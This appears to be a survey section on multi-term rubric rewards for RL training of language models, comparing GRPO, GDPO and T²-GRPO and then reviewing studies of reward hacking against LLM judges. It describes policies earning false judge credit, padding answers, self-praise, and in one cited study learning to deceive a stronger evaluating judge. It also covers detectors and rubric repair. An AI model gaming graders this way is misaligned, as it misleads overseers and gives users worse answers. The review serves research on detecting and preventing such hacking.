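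Terms with different ranges cause a similar problem. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train an assistant to talk with people who have dementia. In their example, the score for achieving the conversation's aim runs from 0 to 8 and has a variance of about 4.0. The score for changes in the patient's distress has a variance of about 0.3, because most turns don't change it. If the two scores have equal weights and vary independently, distress accounts for only 7% of the variance in the reward.

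Normalizing the total also discards information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show with pairs of rollouts and two yes-or-no terms:

| Total rewards in the pair | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

Under GRPO, a rollout that satisfies both terms gets the same advantage as one that satisfies a single term, so it teaches the policy no more. (The paper prints 0.71 instead of 1 because it computes the standard deviation with $G-1$.)

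### Normalizing each term separately

GDPO normalizes each term within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{ik}$$

It then normalizes the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO can also give different advantages to rollouts with equal totals. Suppose four rollouts have totals of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first earned its point for a referral, and the next two earned theirs for recommending fluids. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 for the referral and +0.42 for the fluids, because fewer rollouts earned the referral point. In one of the paper's examples, two rollouts in a group of three satisfy one term and the third satisfies the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO produces non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalized terms cancel exactly, so every advantage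 is zero.

Whether GDPO's distinctions are an improvement depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If a referral and advice about fluids are worth the same, GRPO is right to treat them equally, while GDPO changes their relative value from group to group. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish combinations of continuous scores with the same total, because it adds them up. It also reports better image captions when the scores are normalized separately. But separate normalization can also amplify a judge's noise, since a term on which the rollouts differ by 0.01 gets as much influence as one on which they differ greatly.

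Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools. A program compared its calls with known correct ones, giving a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The averages over five runs were:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
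| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Training without the division failed completely on format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to instability. The rewards' different ranges may also have contributed, because a gap in correctness can be six times as large as a gap in format. The division at least gives format full influence when responses tie on correctness. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

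Another set of experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of no more than 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but higher accuracy in only ten. Its largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, the model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO shortened the responses without the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused.

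### Making an easy term depend on a hard one

With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the length limit within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dipped while it did so. Liu and colleagues tried lowering the weight of the length reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. For GRPO, part of the explanation may be that the weight cancels out when every attempt at a problem is wrong and the attempts differ only in length. It is unclear how often this happened, because the training also filtered some prompts.

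The length reward worked better when it was conditional, so that a response earned it only if it was short enough and its answer was correct. More generally, a conditional reward counts an easy term only when a harder one reaches a chosen threshold.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
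| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the untrained model's accuracy. Lowering the conditional reward's weight steadily increased the number of long responses, as expected. A programming experiment added a third reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four benchmarks.

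A medical rubric could use the same design to give credit for brevity or tone only when the answer includes the referral. In the mathematics experiment, a program could check the answers exactly, but a language model judging whether an answer includes the referral could make the same kinds of errors that affect Lv and colleagues' hard gates.

### When a good score outweighs a violation

GDPO's separate normalization doesn't protect a safety rule. Song and colleagues point out that an unsafe conversation with a goal score of 8 can get a higher advantage than a safe one with a score of 5. The table shows the calculation for an invented group of four conversations, using only the goal score and the safety verdict. The GRPO column subtracts 5 for a violation, as Song and colleagues did when training with GRPO.

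| Goal score | Violation | GRPO | GDPO | T²-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | −0.12 | +0.73 | −16 |
| 5 | No | +0.86 | +0.42 | −0.33 |
| 5 | No | +0.86 | +0.42 | −0.33 |
| 5 | Yes | −1.59 | −1.58 | −16 |

In this group, the plain sum ranks the safe conversations highest and GDPO reverses the order. Normalization removes the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 500 would give the same result. A developer could instead raise the weight that GDPO applies after normalizing, but the gap between safe and unsafe conversations would still depend on how common violations are. The gap is smallest when half the conversations in the group contain one.

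Song and colleagues' method, T²-GRPO (a name that TherapyGym also uses for its turn-level variant), applies its safety penalty outside the group comparison. A judge checks each conversation for four kinds of serious violation, such as agreeing when a patient who has already taken their pills proposes to take another. If it finds one, every reply in the conversation gets an advantage of −16. The other terms add up to at most 5 in either direction, so an unsafe conversation always ranks below a safe one. The penalty also works when every conversation in the group is unsafe, whereas GRPO would cancel a penalty they all shared.

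This veto still has two weaknesses. The unsafe conversation's goal score stays in the ranking, which is why the two safe conversations in the table get slightly negative advantages. Ranking only the safe conversations would avoid this. The penalty is also finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a small rise in violations.

In safe conversations, T²-GRPO also rewards individual replies. The patient simulator, DemMA, outputs labels such as "crying" or "pushing caregiver away" with each turn, and fixed rules convert them into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3. The reward for a reply is the drop in each level, so a reply that takes distress from 3 to 1 earns 2 points. Computing these rewards requires no extra calls to a judge. The algorithm ranks each reply's rewards against those for the same turn in the group's other conversations, spaces the ranks from −1 to 1,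 and adds them to the ranks for the whole conversation.

Song and colleagues prefer ranks because most replies tie at zero. If one reply out of ten reduces distress by a level and nine change nothing, GDPO's normalization gives +3 to the first and −0.33 to the others, while ranking gives +1 and −0.11. The ratio is the same, so in this case ranking makes the update smaller without treating the tied replies any better. Comparing replies from the same turn can also be unfair. A caregiver who calms the patient in the second turn cannot earn more credit for it in the sixth, when slower caregivers may be earning theirs.

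The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, and a much larger Qwen model supplied the training judgments. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in training, scored conversations from 200 new scenarios:

| Training | Quality of care (0–1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| SFT | 0.57 | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with ranks and turn-level credit | 0.82 | 6.8% |
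| T²-GRPO, with all three | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Nearly all of the safety improvement over GDPO comes from the veto, and the improvement in care comes from the ranks and turn-level credit. A group of caregivers and other experts also preferred T²-GRPO's responses, although they compared the quality of care and did not count violations.

The true violation rate is less certain than it appears in the table. The training judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 also assessed 2,000 of the final model's conversations and disagreed about the safety of 47. Song and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.87. These two figures are consistent only if each judge flagged about 10% of the conversations, roughly five times the rate that Claude found. Either those judges were much stricter than Claude, or one of the reported figures is wrong.

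### Groups with nothing to compare

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, tried to reduce the number of groups with tied rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing, when they trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about heart problems. An all-or-nothing reward would treat an answer that meets 17 of 18 criteria like one that meets none, so they give partial credit. Their best reward was

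$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right) \qquad \hat{s} = \max(0,\; s - 0.5\rho)$$

Here $s$ is the share of the available positive points that the answer earns, $\rho$ is the share of the negative points it incurs, and $n$ is the number of criteria. A second version, called Hybrid, gives up to 15 points for partial success and 5 more for a perfect answer.

On 500 heart-related prompts from HealthBench, accuracy rose from 36.2% before RL to 50.2% with the first reward and 49.8% with Hybrid. Two aggregation rules from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a weighted sum and a single overall score, reached 39.6% and 41.2%. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may not appear with a different judge.

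Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the gain to the last factor in the formula, which gives larger rewards on longer rubrics. This explanation is doubtful because all six rollouts for a question share the same rubric, so GRPO's division cancels this factor, along with the 20 at the front. The exponent also has little effect. Four answers with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.33, −0.46, +0.43 and +1.36 with it, and −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 without it. The weighted sum also gives partial credit, so it shouldn't produce many more ties. The improvement may instead come from the weights of the criteria, the treatment of negative points, or chance differences between training runs.

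A practising clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 56 answers from the best model and found 61% clinically acceptable. She judged that 14% risked serious or life-threatening harm if the patient acted on them without further advice. The most common failure was not asking for missing clinical information. She did not review the untrained model's answers, so we can't tell from her ratings whether RL improved the answers.

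The answers in a group may also score differently even though none is good. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Judging by the Rules* that GRPO can then reinforce poor habits, because the least bad answer still gets a positive advantage. Making ties rarer doesn't solve this problem and may cause the policy to learn from more such groups.

### Sensitivity to weights and the KL coefficient

Moderate changes in weights sometimes make little difference to the results. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan reports on rare medical cases. Four of their six reward terms have a weight of 0.2 each: source retrieval, supporting evidence, coverage of the patient's facts and overall quality. The other two, valid tool calls and image placement, have a weight of 0.1 each. They compared this weighting with three others that also kept the retrieval term, and the average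 results of the four differed by only 1.03 points.

Removing the retrieval term and rescaling the rest lowered the average from 71.7 to 69.8. This term rewards search queries that find the published article the patient notes were made from, and writing such queries requires attention to the distinctive features of the case. The drop suggests that including a useful term can matter more than its exact weight, but the drop isn't much larger than the spread among the four weightings. The terms also reward qualities that mostly support one another, so the result may not apply to a safety penalty that conflicts with other goals.

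The KL coefficient had a larger effect in Xu and colleagues' study. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to decide whether sentences in companies' statements on modern slavery meet legal reporting requirements, and to explain each decision. The full reward adds four equally weighted terms, for the format, the required tags, the correct label, and a judge's score for applying the legal rules. In preliminary runs with a coefficient of 0.001, the model earned more of the rewards that a program could check, but its answers were extremely long and poor. A coefficient of 0.04 almost eliminated the problem.

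The reward already had a penalty for excess text, but the penalty is capped. It subtracts 0.001 per surplus character from the tag term, which can't fall below zero. An answer with all the required tags loses the whole term after 1,000 surplus characters, and any text beyond that adds no penalty.

The model still learned under the stronger KL penalty. Its F1 score for the labels rose from 0.29 to 0.56 with the format, tag and label rewards, and to 0.64 after further training with the judge. In the ProRubric experiments, the same coefficient of 0.04 limited coverage to small gains, so a value that prevents very long answers in one task may prevent useful learning in another.

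## How trained models exploit judges and incomplete rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without giving better answers. The first is to exploit judge failures, where the judge credits an answer that doesn't meet a sound criterion. Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby includes "asks the baby's age". A reply might say that the right advice depends on age but never ask, and the judge might still give credit. The second is to exploit rubric omissions. A reply might ask the age and meet every other criterion, but also include 2,000 words of general advice and a wrong dose. If no criterion covers length or false statements, even a perfect judge would give it full marks.

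*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. Gupta and Joshi insist on this distinction because a better judge fixes only judge failures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in the same training runs.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the policy's answers using the same rubrics and grading instructions, but its scores did not count toward the reward.

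Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

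These are percentages of all verdicts, which makes the weak judge look more reliable than it is. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model only about a quarter of the available reward. If the model met about a quarter of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini correctly credited about 18% of all criteria and wrongly credited another 10%, so more than a third of the credits it gave were wrong before training began.

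With the weak judge, the training reward in medicine rose almost to the end of the run. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. So training with the weak judge improved the policy at first, but the later increases in training reward did not reflect further improvement. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together.

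Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, were similar. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

### Measuring false credit

To measure judge failure during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts per subject. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

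$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

$w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Each is otherwise 0.

An invented example with one prompt shows what counts:

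| Criterion | Weight | Judge, before → now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age | 5 | No → yes | 0 |
| Lists signs that need an ambulance | 4 | No → yes | 3 |
| Rules out paracetamol under two months | 3 | No → yes | 1 |
| Says when to seek help again | 3 | Yes → yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 5, so the rate is 5/12, or 42%. The paracetamol criterion doesn't count as false credit because one panel member accepts it. The last criterion doesn't count at all because the judge had already made that mistake at the previous checkpoint.

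| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the new credit was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel but exploited the judge at about the same rate.

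The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at finding the judge's mistakes, because correct new credits become rarer once the policy has learned most of what it can. Random variation between answers can also make a borderline criterion gain, lose and regain credit, and each gain counts as new. Mahmoud and colleagues had enough computing power for only one run per setting, so the exact percentages could differ in a repeat, but the gap between the two judges is very large.

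Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a judge's mistakes are random, and it accepts an unmet criterion with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a met one with probability $\rho^-$. If $r^*$ is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, the average score is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$. With judge error rates of 0.15 and 0.25, a met criterion still scores 0.6 more than an unmet one on average, so the policy gets a weaker signal in the right direction. But if the judge reliably accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce it.

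### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit from the four runs. They gave GPT-5.4 each criterion with the explanations from the training judge and the panel, and had it describe in one sentence why the judge had failed. They then grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Output that the judge credits |
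|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Tells the technician to spin the sample at 4°C and keep the liquid | "Spin the tube at 4°C, then go on to the next step." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Tells the customer that refunds over £200 need a manager's approval | "This is a large refund, so it may take a little longer." |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | States that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent assessment | "Fever can be more serious in young babies, so keep a close eye on yours." |

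In nearly all the compound cases, the answer met one condition and missed another. Incomplete lists accounted for only about 3% of all errors. Nearly half of the errors over implied content involved a missing reason or qualification, such as advice to see a doctor without the required explanation of why. In some of the topic errors, the judge accepted a related but different concept.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics. However, language models sorted the errors, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was also on the panel.

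Compound requirements are hard to avoid in a procedure because steps often have to happen in order or apply only under some condition. The judge's most common error was accepting criteria that were only partly met, even though the grading instructions said to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a clear instruction isn't enough to prevent this error. Splitting each requirement into separate criteria would make judging easier, but adding up their scores would encourage padding. Grouping the criteria, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, works only if the judge checks every part of a long description.

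*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studied the extreme case, in which the response contains none of the required content. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

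To see how much a judge's credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 credited answers and had GPT-5.5 edit each in two ways. One edit removed everything that could satisfy the criterion but kept the general statements, while the other removed general statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit:

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
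|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the content that was supposed to earn the credit made only 11 points more difference than removing general statements. Some of the original answers may have already lacked that content, leaving little to remove. Giving those answers credit would still be a judge failure, but the test can't distinguish it from cases where the judge kept giving credit after the content was actually removed.

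False credit can change which rollouts GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group of four rollouts has a mean reward of 0.5, and one rollout's reward of 0.6 includes 0.2 for a question the assistant never asked. Without the false credit, that rollout would score 0.4 and the group's mean would be 0.45, so the update would discourage it instead of reinforcing it. Fan and Yoon found such reversals when they removed false credit from recorded groups.

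### Knowing when to stop

The exploitation rate requires a panel of three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. They place the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers for each of 300 questions, and measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right] \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

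Here $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, $y$ an answer written with the rubric in view, and $|y|$ its length in tokens. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.75, the gap shrinks to −0.15, so the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric the kind of answer it would write with it.

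Answers written with the rubric are a good standard for this comparison. In medicine, when the untrained model could see the rubric, the panel gave its answers 0.75, about twice the highest reward that the weak-judge policy reached without the rubric. This isn't surprising, because many criteria contain the facts that an answer should state. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 during training, so a decline in the standard doesn't explain why the gap closed.

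The gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end. A developer could therefore keep the checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero. The training reward did not show when the gap stopped closing, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

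The benefit of stopping at the right point was small in these experiments. For the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing it by training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap also can't reveal anything missing from the rubric, because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy that rubric.

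### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for rubric omissions by comparing answers from the original model with answers from the model trained with the strong medical judge. The same three panel models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

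| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges gave higher scores for completeness and lower scores for overall quality. The decline in quality was smaller with the stronger training judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

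Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which require a fact, warning or style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which require avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a stock sentence about seeing a doctor is easy to add.

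The average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For any given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no relationship with presence criteria. Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. An extra false claim can still harm a patient, even if the error rate is unchanged.

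The results without the rubric partly depend on the judges' instructions, which told them to mark down padding and off-topic material and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the original model's shorter answers. The 78.4% result is therefore a comparison between two sets of priorities, and a judge with different instructions might prefer the original model less often.

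The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench questions. Excluding prompts where either comparison was a tie, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric but the original model without it on 33% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% on the medical test set. This fits the explanation, since HealthBench's physicians gave absence criteria 22.5% of the weight. But the researchers used HealthBench only to test the model, so the result doesn't show that training on a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

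Criteria missing from the rubric are probably not the whole explanation either, because a criterion can be included and still have too little effect on the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the same criteria reduced a similar decline.

### Can the panel be wrong?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. Their measure, macro-F1, averages a judge's F1 scores for passes and fails, so a judge can't score well just by favouring the more common verdict.

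| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so some of the 15–28% of its new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The paper calls its exploitation rates lower bounds because the panel has to be unanimous, but this holds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always correct. The comparison with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is more reliable because that judge agreed less with both the panel and the experts. The experts had also assessed answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained with RL against these judges.

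Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

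The correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth 1.7 independent votes. Checking whether an answer states a required fact is a similar task, but nobody has measured this correlation for Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

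RL can teach a policy to exploit weaknesses that judges share. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also learned to deceive the stronger judge used for evaluation.

### Exploiting a criterion's wording

Shan and Shao use the term linguistic reward hacking for answers that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but defeat its purpose. They attribute it to ambiguous criteria and to criteria that name a quality without saying how to recognize it. Their survey describes three forms:

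- **Verbosity exploitation** is padding an answer to satisfy a criterion such as "covers the topic completely". The longer answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments are the survey's main example.
- **Criterion bleeding** is satisfying one criterion at the expense of another. An assistant that refuses every question about a baby's medicine can't recommend a wrong dose, but it doesn't help the parent either.
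- **Surface pattern matching** is repeating the language of a criterion without doing the work, such as writing "I have checked for danger signs" without asking about any.

These categories describe the policy's behaviour, so each can involve a judge failure, a rubric omission or both. A judge has failed if it accepts the sentence about danger signs when the criterion requires questions, but the wording is also at fault if the criterion says only "addresses danger signs". TherapyGym's judge resisted a simple version of this behaviour in the jargon test.

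Shan and Shao present the account as their own synthesis of the literature. Two of their case studies come from Mahmoud and colleagues, so the survey adds a useful vocabulary but little independent evidence. They suggest several warning signs, including rubric scores that diverge from human preferences, unusual correlations between criteria, and scores that change when the rubric is reworded. Evaluators can also verify separately whether the model took the steps it claims. This check suits procedures well, because evaluators can use the conversation log to confirm that the assistant asked a question and the tool log to confirm that it looked up a record.

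They also propose a measure of semantic drift, meaning a change during training in how a criterion applies even though its wording stays the same. A developer would score a fixed set of answers at the start and again at step $t$:

$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}\left(s_t(c_k, x, y),\; s_0(c_k, x, y)\right)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores for criterion $c_k$ at the two times. The measure could reveal drift in a judge that is itself being trained. It wouldn't have detected the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because their judges didn't change. A fixed judge scores the same answers nearly the same way each time, so the measured drift stays close to zero even while the policy learns to exploit the judge. A developer has to check the judge's verdicts on new answers from the policy to detect this exploitation.

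## Controlled tests of reward hacking, and countermeasures

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all the mistakes the judge makes, so it is hard to tell when the policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this problem by planting a known bias in the judge. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

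$$r = J + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the reply and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus for that feature, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. A reply with a rubric score of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.1 if the second judge finds the feature. Because the researchers record $J$ and $b$ separately, they can see when training starts to raise the bonus without improving the rubric score. $J$ lacks the planted bias, but it still comes from a language model with biases of its own.

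The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions. On each task they tested four biases, one per run, which favored particular words, blessing phrases, a particular output format, or answers that praise themselves. They date the onset of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs containing the favored feature have both passed a threshold.

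| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | – | None | – |
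| Output format | Medical | – | None | – |

### How soon and how fast

Discoverability is how soon a policy begins to exploit a bias. Wang and colleagues relate it to how often the feature appears in good answers before the hacking starts. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds that a successful answer contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If 10 of 100 successful answers and 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (10/90) / (17/83), or about 0.54. The policy began to exploit features with ratios near 1 within about 120 steps, but took more than 450 to begin exploiting self-praise. The proposed explanation is that training towards good answers also makes the features they contain more common, and makes features found mostly in bad answers less common.

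Six runs are too few to establish this, and the initial frequency of a feature probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suspect that two of the biases went unexploited because the policy rarely produced the relevant features. In that case, the cold-start problem helps the developer, because RL can't reinforce behaviour that the policy never produces.

Exploitability is how fast the trick spreads after its onset. In five of the six runs, the trick's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the output format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The format was also harder for the untrained model to produce. When told to use each feature, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and at least 95% for the others.

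Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, training with the clean reward raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A trial run of 300 steps would have ended before self-praise appeared. A general preference test might also have missed it, because on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored higher than the model trained on the clean reward (10.5 versus 8.5). In an assistant that follows procedures, self-praise might take the form of a closing line such as "This advice follows the guideline in full".

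The table's last column comes from an automatic detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log. It has access to the prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a possible trick, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. Its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the total error came from the output format, which spread so gradually that its onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

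All six runs contained hacking, so these accuracy figures don't measure the false alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted trick, which earned a large bonus. An ordinary judge is likely to have many weaknesses, and a policy that exploits several a little may be harder to detect in the log.

### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can look for some weaknesses before the policy has a chance to find them. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced in October 2026, attacks a rubric and then repairs it. Each round has up to four stages:

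1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but seriously fail the task.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, another model checks, without seeing the rubric, whether the flaw is real and serious.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch this flaw and similar ones.
4. The judge grades the bad answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

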